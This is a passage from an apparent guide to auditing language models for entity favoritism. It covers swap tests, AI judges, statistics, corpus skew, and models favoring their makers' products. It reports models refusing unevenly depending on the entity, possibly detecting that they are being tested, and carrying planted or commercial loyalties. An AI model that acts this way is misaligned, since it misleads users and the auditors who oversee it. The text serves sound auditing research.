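Chen and Xiao (2026) show in *Beyond the Name* that a forced choice can be badly misleading. They wrote 620 résumés that differed only in an additional-information section, which could hint at an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. Nine open-weight models compared each résumé that had the section with a copy without it, in both orders.

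When the instructions forbade ties, the models overwhelmingly picked whichever résumé came first. They also tended to prefer the copy with the extra section, whatever background it suggested. The forced choices produced a selection-rate ratio (one group's selection rate divided by another's) of 0.39 against an Anglo comparator. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. When the instructions allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94 percent of comparisons, and the apparent discrimination disappeared. When the models scored résumés from 0 to 100, minority and Anglo versions differed by less than 0.13 points.

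Suppose a model compares merger offers from A and B a hundred times. It rates the offers equal in 95 comparisons, A's better in three and B's better in two. If the answer format doesn't allow "equal", the model might settle the 95 ties by choosing the name that comes first in the alphabet. A would then win 98 to 2, although the model rated one offer better in only five comparisons.

Allowing ties can hide a model's leaning. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) audited twelve models, mostly "decision models" that choose from fixed options and attach probabilities instead of writing text. One of them, Jev, declined to choose on 99.5 percent of questions whose context left the answer open, so its choices looked almost unbiased. On one such question, about whether a judge or a line cook speaks proper English, it gave a probability of 0.64 to declining,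 0.36 to the judge and zero to the cook. Over all eleven categories of question, the probabilities leaned slightly further toward stereotypes than the choices did.

When a system doesn't provide probabilities, the auditor can break ties by changing the offers. If the model calls equal bids from A and B a tie, the auditor raises B's bid in small steps until the model prefers it, then does the same with A's. If B's bid has to rise more than A's, the model favors A, even though it called the equal bids a tie.

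Option order needs a separate control. Mozo Quesada and colleagues asked every multiple-choice question twice, with the first two options swapped the second time. The swap changed between 0 and 72.6 percent of choices, depending on the model and the category. Rerunning the same questions in a different shuffle changed only 0.52 percent, so the changes were due to option order rather than chance.

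Yes-or-no questions were no more reliable. Asked whether sentence 1 was more stereotypical than sentence 2, Qwen3.5-9B almost always said yes, so it identified the stereotypical sentence with probability 1.000 when that sentence came first and 0.005 when it came second. The average, about 0.50, looks like perfect neutrality. For gpt-oss-20B, the probabilities in the two orders were 0.826 and 0.807, so it was responding to the content. Averaging over both orders removes the position bias, but the auditor has to report both figures to show whether the model was responding to the content. For the packaging firm, this means asking "Should we decline?" as often as "Should we agree?".

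Refusals are hard to score in every answer format. In *Poli-Bias*, Qwen3.5-122B rejected the premise of the scenario for only one of the two countries in 22.3 percent of pairs that involved conflict or tension. Leaving out all pairs with a rejected premise lowered the model's inconsistency score from 4.96 to 3.27. Dropping refusals discards evidence of real unequal treatment, since a user asking about one country got an analysis and a user asking about the other did not. Scoring refusals as bad answers mixes refusals to engage with low opinions. It is better to report how often each name draws a refusal separately from the average score of the remaining answers.

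### When the grader favors an entity

Free-text answers need a grader, and auditors increasingly use another language model, called an AI judge. These judges generally do well. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) combined ten models, four rating scales and three levels of instruction into 120 judge designs, and compared their ratings of sentences with those of human annotators. The average rating of a design was off by only 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 7. The choice of judge model mattered most, though changing the scale alone could move the average by as much as 0.93 points. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two equivalent sets of grading instructions, worded differently, gave different majority verdicts in 5 of 20 cases.

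Much of the judge's scoring error cancels in an entity-swap test. If a judge adds half a point to every answer, both scores in a pair rise equally and the asymmetry stays the same. But an error that depends on the entity can create a false asymmetry. If the judge is biased toward A and gives 0.4 points more to any advice in A's favor, an auditor will find an asymmetry of +0.4 in a model that gives identical advice about both companies.

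Model judges respond to names. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had three models score the writing in four of his own texts, changing only the filename in the prompt. Compared with a neutral filename, one naming a rival company's model raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores by an average of 0.28 points out of 10 and lowered Gemini 4 Argon's by 0.18. Some shifts on single texts were larger. Claude scored a book excerpt 0.56 points lower when it was labeled as Claude's own than when it had a rival's label, but scored an exam answer 0.75 points higher. A judge that looks neutral on average may be far from neutral on the texts in a particular audit. Praise in a label can also affect scores. In *Structured but Fragile* (2026), a study of cybersecurity decisions, a poor strategy called "optimal defender" could outscore the real optimum when the optimum had a neutral name.

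The remedy is to remove the name from the answer before the judge sees it, as the auditor did in the merger example. Other details that identify the entity also need to be removed. Abboud and colleagues replaced pairs of countries with "Country X" and "Country Y", then asked their judges to guess the originals. When they replaced only the countries' names, one judge, GLM-4.7, identified both countries in 45 percent of pairs in active conflict. When they also replaced nationalities, capitals, leaders and well-known places, it identified both in 10 percent. For a company, the details to replace would include products, executives, subsidiaries and headquarters.

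Masking hardly changed the inconsistency score from the main judge, Claude Opus 4.5. Out of 15 points, the score fell by 0.25 for countries in conflict or tension and by 0.05 for fictional countries. Masking also rarely reversed the verdict on a single pair. When the judge named a favored country both with and without masking, it named the same one 92 percent of the time. But for 11 of 24 countries, the overall balance of verdicts moved closer to even. Among the pairs in which one side did better, the share favoring Israel fell from 78 to 50 percent and the share favoring the United States from 79 to 54 percent, while Ukraine's fell only from 82 to 72 percent. The design cannot show whether the judge had brought its own views of these countries or had properly used knowledge that the masking removed. A test for loyalty depends on which side is favored, so it is not enough to show that masking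 hardly changes the overall score.

The placeholders can also cause problems, since GLM-4.7 was biased toward one of the two labels. Assigning them at random solves this. Having people grade a sample also helps. In *Poli-Bias*, two annotators agreed with each other more closely than either judge agreed with them. Weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.75 between the annotators and 0.50 between them and Claude. However, the researchers had picked half of the pairs in that sample because the two judges disagreed on them. On the randomly chosen half, the gap was smaller, at 0.81 and 0.69.

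### How many independent answers there are

The auditor collected sixty answers about each company, but they came from only three questions. With so few questions, the 95 percent interval around the asymmetry of +0.4 runs from about −1.6 to +2.4, so the test has not established which company the model favors.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from all the questions someone might have asked. With n templates and K sampled answers to each, the uncertainty of an average score has two parts:

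variance of the average = (variance between templates + variance between answers ÷ K) ÷ n

The measured difference between names varies between templates and between repeated samples of the same template. Sampling each template more often reduces only the second kind of variation, while adding templates reduces both. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) divides the variation in the same way for comparisons between two models. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) warns that more sampling does not remove the influence of a fixed choice, such as the judge's scoring method. The auditor has to vary that choice and report how the results change.

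Suppose the auditor now writes forty templates and samples each ten times for company A. Answers to the same template resemble one another, with a correlation of 0.5. The 400 answers are then worth

400 ÷ (1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5) = 400 ÷ 5.5 ≈ 73

independent ones. Sampling each template a thousand times would raise this only to about 80. Writing eighty templates and sampling each five times would raise it to 133, with no more answers than before.

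Ignoring this makes a result look far more certain than it is. Miller calculated the standard error both ways for Anthropic models on a reading test with many questions per passage, and the correct one was three times as large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) now does the correct calculation.

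Temperature is the setting that controls how random a model's sampling is. Miller advises against lowering it to remove the randomness, unless the auditor wants to study the model at that lower temperature. At temperature zero, a model always gives its most likely answer. If it would otherwise approve A's offer 51 percent of the time and B's 49 percent of the time, it will now always approve A's offer and never B's, so a gap of two points becomes a gap of a hundred.

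### Comparing the two sides template by template

A swap test puts both companies through the same templates. Some questions invite warm answers whichever company they name, and the auditor can remove this shared variation by subtracting B's score from A's within each template before averaging.

Suppose single answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, with half of the variance coming from the template. The auditor uses the same forty templates for both companies, collects ten answers per company for each template, and again finds an asymmetry of +0.4. Treating all 800 answers as independent gives a standard error of 0.14, which is too small. Accounting for the templates but treating the two sides as unrelated gives 0.33, and the result looks like noise. If the template effects for A and B have a correlation of 0.8, the paired calculation gives 0.17. The 95 percent interval then runs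 from about 0.06 to 0.74, and the auditor can say with some confidence that the model's answers favor A.

A cluster bootstrap gives such an interval without a formula. The computer draws forty templates at random from the original forty, with repeats allowed, and keeps all twenty answers for each draw. It calculates the asymmetry, repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95 percent of the results. Abboud and colleagues did this with 10,000 draws of their scenario templates. Drawing single answers, or single paraphrases of the same question, would repeat the original mistake. The method also needs enough templates. Resampling three questions can produce only ten different sets, and Popov, who had four texts, judged that too few to cluster.

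For yes-or-no answers, the usual paired test is McNemar's. Suppose the auditor asks for one decision about each company on 200 separate scenarios:

| | B approved | B rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **A approved** | 110 | 22 |
| **A rejected** | 8 | 60 |

The model approves A in 132 cases and B in 118. It treats them alike in 170 scenarios, which don't show which one it favors. McNemar's test therefore uses only the other 30, of which 22 favor A and 8 favor B. If the model had no preference, a split at least this uneven would happen about 1.6 percent of the time. With a test that ignored the pairing, that probability would be about 15 percent, and the difference would go undetected. If several scenarios were built from one template, they would again count as a cluster, and the auditor would need the bootstrap.

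All these calculations treat the model as fixed, so they leave out the variation between training seeds, which matters for claims about what a training procedure does. They also can't detect a fault in the instrument. An easy way to check for one is to run the whole test with A's name on both sides. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does something similar by comparing two samples from the same model, where any difference it finds must be a false positive.

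### Screening many entities

An auditor who does not know whom a model might serve may test a long list of companies, governments and politicians. With 120 entities and the usual 5 percent threshold, about six will show a significant difference by chance even if the model treats them all alike, about three of them favored and three disfavored. The paired result for company A, with a p-value of about 0.02, would be fairly good evidence of a difference if the auditor had named A as the suspect beforehand. It is weaker evidence if A was picked out from the 120 results, because two or three entities should have p-values that low by chance.

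Corrections for multiple tests address this by setting a stricter threshold for each result. Holm's method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 120 entities, the smallest must be below 0.05 ÷ 120, or about 0.0004, the next below 0.05 ÷ 119, and so on until one fails. This keeps the chance of even one false flag below 5 percent. The Benjamini-Hochberg method, which Vohra and Ravikiran used, limits the expected share of false flags among all flags. It is more lenient when several results are strong, so ten p-values below 0.0042 would all pass. It suits a first screen, where a false lead only means some further testing, but Holm's method is better before a public accusation.

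Neither method helps if the auditor also tried four scoring scales and three judges and reported the combination that gave the best result. To guard against this, the auditor can preregister the test by publishing the entities, templates, judge, main comparison and rules for refusals before collecting any data. Popov registered the prediction that filenames naming an AI would lower a text's score. The filenames raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores by 0.12 points, and the registration lets anyone see that he had expected the opposite. Auditors can still add work that was not in the plan. Vohra and Ravikiran decided to collect their 12,000 extra ranked places after seeing the first estimate, said so, and kept them separate from the 36 planned comparisons.

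The last safeguard is to confirm a finding on templates that played no part in producing it. The auditor screens all 120 entities on one set of forty templates, retests only the flagged ones on another forty, and counts a flag as confirmed if it is significant again in the same direction. If no entity is special, this reduces the expected number of false flags from six to 0.15. About one such audit in seven would still flag an entity wrongly, and a correction at the second stage reduces that further. The second set must use new templates, because a quirk of wording that raised a company's score the first time will raise it again in fresh answers to the old ones. In one screen, described below with the work on models' internals, the findings did not hold up when the researchers used more prompts.

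## Preferences learned from pretraining text

An asymmetry that persists on new templates is real, but it may be unintended. Anyone alleging deliberate training first has to account for corpus skew, the uneven coverage of different entities in pretraining text.

### From news stories to advice

Suppose the pretraining text contains 1,000 passages about mergers with company A and 1,000 about mergers with company B, and the merger fails in 150 of A's passages and 300 of B's. A model that fits this text well will assign failure a probability of about 15 percent after a sentence that introduces a merger with A, and about 30 percent with B. B's name will also raise the probability of words like "lawsuit" and "write-down" in many other contexts, including some that appear nowhere in the training text.

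Fine-tuning then teaches the model to answer questions. The examples of good advice may never mention A or B, but training on them favors answers that use what the model has learned about the parties to a deal. When the packaging firm asks about B, cautious openings are more likely than they would be for A. The rest of the answer tends to follow from the opening, since an answer that begins "I would be careful here" usually goes on to list risks. A moderate difference in the pretraining text can therefore produce a different recommendation.

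A model can learn preferences from more than the tone of its training text. If articles usually describe A as the buyer and B as the firm in need of rescue, a model may treat B as the weaker partner even though no article criticizes it. Coverage of scandals also depends on who investigates them. If a free press reports all of one company's faults, while a worse company in another country gets almost no critical coverage, the model's advice will favor the worse company.

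### An audit with 1.9 billion data points

Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) ran the largest entity-swap audit so far, in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*. They tested the names of 984 politicians, 1,200 companies and the world's countries and territories. For each kind of entity, they chose four classification tasks, such as judging a country's diplomatic credibility or a company's financial risk, and generated about 1,000 sentences per task with a blank for the name. They ran 16 open-weight models in English, Russian and Chinese, with four versions of the instructions.

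Each sentence contains enough evidence to determine the correct label. For example, one describes a country whose funding claims collapsed when its partners asked for verification, so the label should be "not credible" whether the country is Sweden or Algeria. The asymmetry should therefore be zero, even though the real entities differ in merit.

The researchers checked whether synthetic sentences give similar results to real ones. They took news text, tweets, financial text and fact-checked claims from existing datasets, blanked out the entities and had GPT-5.1 rewrite details that could confound the comparison. They then compared each entity's score on these sentences with its score on the synthetic ones. For two versions of Llama-3-70B, the correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.98.

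The score measures how an entity does relative to all the others in the same sentence:

score = (result for this entity − average result for all entities) ÷ standard deviation across entities

Averaged over sentences, tasks, models, languages and instructions, the extremes were:

| | Among the highest | Among the lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians | Jacinda Ardern (+0.55), Alexei Navalny (+0.50), Joe Biden (+0.37) | Donald Trump (−0.87), Silvio Berlusconi (−0.63), Marine Le Pen (−0.52) |
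| Countries and territories | Sweden (+0.62), Denmark (+0.60), Norway (+0.58) | North Korea (−1.26), Gaza Strip (−1.01), Syria (−0.91) |
| Companies | Google (+0.82), Microsoft (+0.69), Coca-Cola (+0.64) | PDVSA, Venezuela's state oil company (−0.59), Zimbabwe Defence Industries (−0.54) |

Differences between groups were smaller. Politicians from the center to the left averaged +0.040, and those on the right and far right averaged −0.052. Western countries averaged +0.277 and those in the Global South −0.053. For companies, the averages were +0.045 for Western ones and −0.023 for those from the Global South. Pharmaceutical, real estate and defense companies scored below average, while retailers scored above it.

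The pattern also changed with the task. Israel averaged +0.149 on three tasks but −0.427 when models had to detect breaches of international law. Financial companies scored well on product quality but badly on regulatory violations. Women made up about a fifth of the politicians but took all ten of the top places on leadership. Models evidently learn more than a general level of approval for each name, so an auditor who tests only one kind of question can get the direction of a preference wrong.

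The average absolute score was 0.105 for larger models and 0.076 for smaller ones. Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of requests and good answers, made scores smaller. The average was 0.346 for tuned models and 0.432 for base models, a very small difference relative to the spread of scores. The paper gives the same two figures for variation between languages, so one pair may be an error. Base models had preferences in the same directions as tuned models, which suggests that these preferences existed before fine-tuning. English prompts produced larger scores than Russian or Chinese ones, but changing the language did not remove the preference for the West.

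These figures are easy to misread because dividing by the standard deviation stretches small differences to the same scale as large ones. When a sentence makes the answer clear, swapping names may change the model's probabilities by only a fraction of a percentage point. The scores therefore show how consistently a model ranks the names, not how often a name changes the label. Larger models may have learned more about the entities and so rank them more consistently.

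Elbouanani and colleagues think that low scores for PDVSA and for TEPCO, the operator of the Fukushima nuclear plant, may reflect widely reported controversies. That is plausible, but they did not search any training text to check it.

### Home countries

*Do language models favor their home countries?*, a 2025 study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, tested whether a model's country of origin predicts its preferences. GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Grok and the French model Mistral each rated six world leaders many times on domestic policy, international relations, human rights and the environment, from 1 (very unfavorable) to 5 (very favorable).

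DeepSeek, a Chinese model, consistently rated Emmanuel Macron above Xi Jinping. Among countries, it rated Taiwan and Japan highest. Mistral rated Macron no higher than the other models did. Grok was very positive about Volodymyr Zelenskyy, although Elon Musk, whose company makes it, was publicly criticizing him at the time.

DeepSeek rated Xi and Vladimir Putin significantly higher than the three Western models did, and it was more favorable to Xi and China in Chinese than in English. In the study, absolute bias is a comparison within one model, and relative bias is a comparison between models. A model can show absolute bias against a leader and relative bias toward him. Suppose a Chinese model gives Macron 3.8 and Xi 3.3, while Western models give them 3.8 and 2.5. A plain swap test on the Chinese model finds a preference for Macron of 0.5, but the model rates Xi 0.8 higher than the Western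 models do.

The study considers two explanations for this relative favoritism. DeepSeek's developers may have used more Chinese text (corpus skew), or they may have added guardrails, rules that restrict what a model says. Higher ratings in Chinese fit corpus skew. There is also direct evidence of guardrails, because DeepSeek's written reasoning about Xi routinely mentioned avoiding sensitive topics such as Taiwan and Xinjiang, which then did not come up in its answers. Both explanations may well be true, but an auditor who saw only that DeepSeek preferred Macron would have had no evidence of either.

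### Whether these preferences affect behavior

A preference would matter little if it appeared only when someone asked for a rating. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, checked whether preferences carry over into other tasks. They had five unnamed frontier models choose between every pair of 72 entities and ranked the entities from these choices. They then used separate prompts in which the same entities could receive a donation.

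The models' advice closely followed their preferences. When a simulated user asked which of two entities to donate to, the correlation between preference and advice was between 0.94 and 0.98 in all five models. When the user asked how to divide $100,000, it was between 0.80 and 0.91. Both questions are similar to asking the model what it prefers, and the first prompt said that the choice was subjective, which may have invited the model to use its own taste. All five models also refused more often when the less-preferred entities were involved. Three models almost always called the donation a personal decision in refusals involving favored entities, but cited neutrality in over a quarter of refusals involving the least-favored ones.

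The quality of work changed much less. The models answered yes-or-no reading questions for a user who would donate any winnings to a named entity. Two models were more accurate for entities they preferred, one tended to be less accurate for them, and two showed no clear relationship. In the model with the strongest effect, accuracy rose from 88.9 percent for the least-preferred entities to 89.5 percent for the most-preferred. On harder tasks that required web searches or computer hacking, preferences made no significant difference, but the researchers used only ten entities per model and could have missed a small effect.

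Later work is also mixed. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found that a single ranking predicted 94 percent of seven models' choices among countries, religions, animals and policies, but it also found a gap between these preferences and the models' behavior. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that how long models persisted at a task depended on who would receive the resulting donation.

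Corpus skew should therefore appear mostly in advice and refusals. It would be more surprising for a model to do visibly worse work for one company, and corpus skew would be a less convincing explanation. The merger question is a request for advice, so it is the kind of prompt where an unintended preference is likely to appear.

### Favoritism toward a model's own maker

When a model favors the company that built it, the cause is especially hard to identify, because skewed pretraining text, the model's knowledge of its maker and commercial intent would each produce the same result.

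Skew in web text that all the developers use is a poor explanation for the favoritism that *Corporate Loyalty*, the preregistered audit, found for xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI. If that text is more favorable to OpenAI than to xAI, every company's models should be too, and Finke and Casper's adjustment for each news story removes that difference. Skew in text that only one developer uses could still be responsible.

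Grok 4.3 gave one of the most extreme answers after it was shown a blog post about Grok consulting Musk's posts before answering a political question. When the user asked whether to change any dealings with xAI, Grok advised no changes and called the company's quick response a point in its favor. A keyword search flagged doubts about whether a story was genuine in 22 percent of the Anthropic models' answers about Anthropic and 9 percent of their answers about other companies. Some stories were newer than the models' training data, which could make them look invented, but adjusting for this hardly changed the estimate of favoritism. At all four companies, the newest model showed the least favoritism. This may be because newer models are fairer or because they are better at recognizing a test.

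Another group of experiments changed the model's apparent identity. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, gave models a list of good and bad words and had them put one of two model names after each. On the public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude all attached the good words overwhelmingly to their own names. The researchers then tried GPT-4o through its API, the interface that programmers use, which leaves out the website's system prompt. The preference vanished. Without that prompt, the model did not reliably know what it was, and would readily say that it was Claude 2.0. One added line about its identity brought the preference back, and a false line reversed it:

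| How the researchers reached GPT-4o | Answers favoring GPT over Gemini |
|---|---|
| Public website | 98.4% |
| API, no identity given | 52.7% |
| API, told it was ChatGPT | 94.3% |
| API, told it was Gemini | 0.2% |

Preferences between the companies behind the models reversed in the same way. Preferences between their chief executives shifted in three of four comparisons, but the better-known executives kept an advantage. The effect even appeared for Kingo, a fictional model. No pretraining text praises Kingo, so the model must have been favoring whatever it took itself to be. The experiments don't show where this tendency comes from. The model could have learned it from pretraining text, since people tend to write favorably about themselves, or from being fine-tuned to present itself as a helpful assistant. The task also forced a choice between two names, which can make a slight preference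 look overwhelming.

Commercial consequences are easier to see in code. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 kinds of programming job that need an outside service, such as file storage or translation, for which several companies sell comparable products. They compared ten models linked to one of these companies with three that were not (DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and Grok-4.1 Fast). Gemini 2.5 Flash chose a Google service 47.0 percent of the time, 18.8 percentage points more than the three controls' average of 28.2 percent. When the models worked as agents and built whole sets of files, the gap grew to 39.2 points.

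The controls matter because models often choose popular services even when they have no link to the provider. IBM's Granite 4.0 H Small had a small, statistically significant tilt toward its maker, even though it chose IBM only 3.2 percent of the time and Google 41.7 percent, because the controls almost never chose IBM. Six of the ten linked models tilted significantly toward their makers when writing single pieces of code. Two tilted significantly away from their makers, including Amazon's Nova-2 Lite, at −13.8 points, while Amazon's Nova Pro was at +12.2. A company-wide policy of promoting its own services would not obviously produce opposite results in two of its models. As agents, all seven of the linked models tested favored their makers. Catal and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence of intent.

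*The Quiet Bundling*, a study of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, shows that the result depends heavily on the model's role. As code reviewers, the agents showed no meaningful favoritism when the researchers randomly labeled the same code as the work of Claude, Codex or a human. When they had to write a program that called an AI model, Claude Code chose Anthropic's software more than 80 percent of the time, and Codex almost always chose OpenAI's. When they were asked to design an evaluation system and could pick any model as the judge, each agent nearly always picked one from its own company. Codex often changed its choice when the prompt said the rival was better, but Claude Code rarely did.

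The researchers also ran the same Claude model through the API, without the software and instructions that make up Claude Code. When the prompt described OpenAI's software as better, the model chose Anthropic's 88 percent of the time in Claude Code but 16 percent through the API. When the prompt recommended a competitor as judge, the rate at which it chose itself fell from 92 to 7 percent. Most of the favoritism therefore came from the product around the model. Claude Code's instructions describe a tool for working with Anthropic's software, and the model cited this description in its written reasoning. The instructions may also tell the model that it is Claude, which Lehr and colleagues' results suggest could be enough to cause favoritism. Adding only that statement to the API prompt would help separate the two explanations.

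An auditor can extend the ordinary swap test, which changes the company in the question, by also telling the model that company A made it, that company B made it, or nothing about who made it. If the model favors whichever company it is told made it, the stated identity is causing the favoritism. If it favors its real maker regardless, the auditor should look for a cause in the training data or in fine-tuning, though the model may also have learned its identity too strongly for the prompt to override it. Even favoritism that comes entirely from a stated identity doesn't rule out intent by the company, because the company writes its product's instructions.

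### Testing the corpus explanation

Corpus skew can explain almost any asymmetry after the fact, so an auditor should test that explanation before accepting it. The most direct test is to search the training text. Most leading developers keep theirs secret, but the pretraining data for some open models, such as OLMo, is public. The auditor collects passages that mention company A and comparable companies, under all their usual names, and has graders score how each passage portrays the company. As in the swap test, the graders should not see the name. They should score the portrayal of the company rather than the tone of the passage, since "A recovered millions from a fraudster" describes a crime but reflects well on A. The auditor should count mentions separately, because a famous company may get bad press.

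The auditor then checks whether tone predicts the model's preferences across, say, 200 companies. If it does, and A's asymmetry is about what its press coverage predicts, corpus skew is a good explanation. If A scores far above companies with similar coverage, there is probably another cause. This evidence is only correlational, because a well-run company may deserve both good press and favorable treatment from the model. A stronger test would swap the names A and B throughout the text, pretrain a small model on each version, and see whether the preference moves to the other name. This test is expensive, and a small model may not behave like a large one.

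When a model's training data is secret, an auditor can check whether unrelated developers' models have the same preference. Much of their pretraining text comes from the same public web, so they should share its skew. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, showed twelve models from six providers pairs of equivalent news stories, research papers and product offers that differed in the named source. Where models had strong preferences among sources, their rankings agreed closely, which the researchers think may reflect shared web data. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* also found similar preferences across developers, including some that presumably nobody trained on purpose. The models valued people from sub-Saharan Africa well above people from Western Europe. This reverses the tilt toward Western countries in the 1.9-billion-point audit, so an auditor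 needs to ask each developer's model the same questions before comparing them.

Suppose the suspect model favors A by 0.4 points on the merger questions, and models from six other developers favor A by 0.2 to 0.5. The suspect's preference is then typical, and an accusation against its developer would need other evidence. If the other six all fall between −0.1 and +0.1, shared web text is a poor explanation for the suspect's preference.

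A preference shared by other models makes deliberate training less likely without excluding it. For example, the other models might share the preference 90 percent of the time if it came from the corpus, and 30 percent of the time if somebody had planted it in the suspect. Finding that they share it would then give a likelihood ratio of one third, reducing the odds of deliberate training to a third of what they were. Other models might share a planted preference for several reasons. Whoever plants a loyalty may choose a principal that models already like, so that the addition is hard to see. Developers also train on one another's outputs, which can spread a planted preference to models whose makers know nothing about it. Several developers may face the same commercial or political pressure, and somebody may have seeded the public web with favorable text.

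Even a preference that only one model has can arise without deliberate training, because developers use different mixtures of languages and sources. Grok's training data, for example, includes a large amount of text from the social network X. Ordinary fine-tuning can also change preferences. Khan and colleagues compared two models built on the same Llama base, one that Meta had tuned to follow instructions and one that DeepSeek had tuned on its own model's reasoning. Their preferences among news sources differed markedly, although nothing suggests that either company had set out to change them.

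## Name frequency and tokenization

A model may treat two companies differently even if nobody has written anything good or bad about either. One name may appear in the training text a million times and the other fifty times. The tokenizer may keep one name as a single token and split the other into four. An auditor who ignores these differences can mistake an obscure company for a disfavored one.

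### How a name becomes tokens

Many current models use a tokenizer built by byte-pair encoding, which *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes. The algorithm splits a large body of text into bytes (for English, single characters), then repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbors into a new token. After tens of thousands of merges, common words are whole tokens and rare ones are still in pieces. The finished tokenizer applies the same merges to new text in the same order, so it always splits a given word the same way.

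Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) point out in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* that a tokenizer may keep "Emily" whole but split "Emilee" into "Emi" and "lee". The split depends on the model. An and Rudinger (2023) report in *Nichelle and Nancy* that "Nancy" is one token in BERT, an older language model, but two in GPT-2, "N" and "ancy". Capital letters and a preceding space can also change the split, so an auditor should tokenize the whole prompt and count the name's tokens there.

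### What rarity does to an answer

Models are worse at recalling facts about rare subjects, even facts they have learned. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first checked whether a model could supply each fact when given the passage leading up to it. Gemini-3-Pro could do so for 99.5 percent of facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5 percent from the least-viewed fifth. When asked ordinary questions about the facts it had supplied, it consistently answered correctly for 84.6 percent of the popular ones but only 63.3 percent of the rare ones. Letting the model reason before answering narrowed this gap from 21 points to 12.5. A model advising the packaging firm might therefore fail to mention something important it has learned about an obscure partner, especially with reasoning switched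 off.

The effect of rarity differs in size between models. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), GPT-5.4's recall rose from 0.24 for the least popular group of entities to 0.39 for the most popular, while Llama 4 Scout's stayed below 0.09 in every group. An auditor therefore has to measure the effect on the suspect model and can't use an estimate from another one.

Rarity can also make a model decline to answer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found internal features in the Gemma 2 models that distinguish names the model recognizes from names it doesn't. The "unknown" feature activated on Wilson Brown, an invented basketball player, and on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". Strengthening this feature made the smaller model refuse nearly every question in the test. The researchers found the features in the base model, but the same features also controlled refusals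 in the fine-tuned chat model. Training a model to decline questions it can't answer could therefore create a new difference in how it responds to a famous company and an obscure one, even if no training example mentioned either.

When a model does answer, its errors also vary with how well known the subject is. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), 94 percent of LLaMA-3-8B's answers about the least-viewed subjects were errors unconnected to anything it had learned about them. For the most-viewed subjects, the share was 34 percent, and another 14 percent of answers were errors based on a real association with the subject. A model might also confuse a rare company with a better-known one that has a similar name, since the names may share most of their tokens. To catch this, the auditor can ask the model what each company does and who runs it.

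### Whether the split itself matters

Names that a tokenizer keeps whole are usually also common, so comparing them with names that it splits does not isolate the effect of the split. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) solved this problem by comparing strings near the edge of the vocabulary. The builder of a tokenizer ranks possible tokens and keeps, say, the first 32,000. Strings just inside and just outside the cutoff are very similar, so a jump in the model's predictions there is evidence that the token itself has an effect. In small models, giving a string its own token made it up to 17 times as probable. In models with 850 million parameters, the ratio was about 2.7, and today's leading models are far larger.

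This effect concerns text that the model writes, so it could bias a test that asks the model to name the better partner. It matters less when the prompt names the partner and the model only scores the offer.

Researchers can also vary the tokenization while keeping the name and its frequency fixed, for example by splitting "Emily" into "Em" and "ily". Zheng and colleagues split whole prompts at random and tested three fine-tuned models on 20 benchmarks. The models kept between 73.1 percent (OLMo-2-7B) and 93.4 percent (Qwen-2.5-7B) of their usual performance. Base models produced garbled text, apparently because they treated the odd splits as misspellings and continued in the same style. Random splitting is a harsher test than swapping one name because it affects every part of the prompt and uses splits that the models never saw in training.

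Translated names may be more sensitive to how they are split into tokens. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, repeated the test in 27 languages. Random splits lowered average performance by 24 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, 11 percent for Qwen3-8B and 10 percent for Gemma-3-12B. Performance fell more in languages whose words normally take more tokens.

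### Early evidence from first names

An and Rudinger studied whether models treat first names differently because of the race and gender they suggest or because of the number of tokens in each name. They collected 686 names, with up to 30 for each combination of race or ethnicity, gender and token count, and put them into multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations. The right answer did not depend on the name. For each name, they recorded how often the model chose wrong answers containing a particular word. When the character was called Nichelle, for example, BERT chose wrong answers containing "violent" 183 times out of 5,457. They did this for 736 words, and the results formed a profile of each name.

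They then tried to tell groups of names apart by their profiles alone, using a simple rule that would be right about half the time if the model ignored names. For BERT, the rule was right almost every time. It separated one-token names of Black women from one-token names of White women, as well as names of the same race and gender that had different token counts. Results for RoBERTa and GPT-2 were similar but weaker. Fine-tuning BERT on questions with names spread evenly over the groups did not remove the differences, which suggests that they came at least partly from pretraining.

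Demographics and token count therefore each had an effect after the researchers controlled for the other. But small, consistent differences are enough to separate two groups of profiles, so the rule's accuracy does not measure how much a name changes the answers. The researchers also did not match the groups on name frequency, so part of the apparent effect of token count may come from rarity.

### Closer matching in 2026

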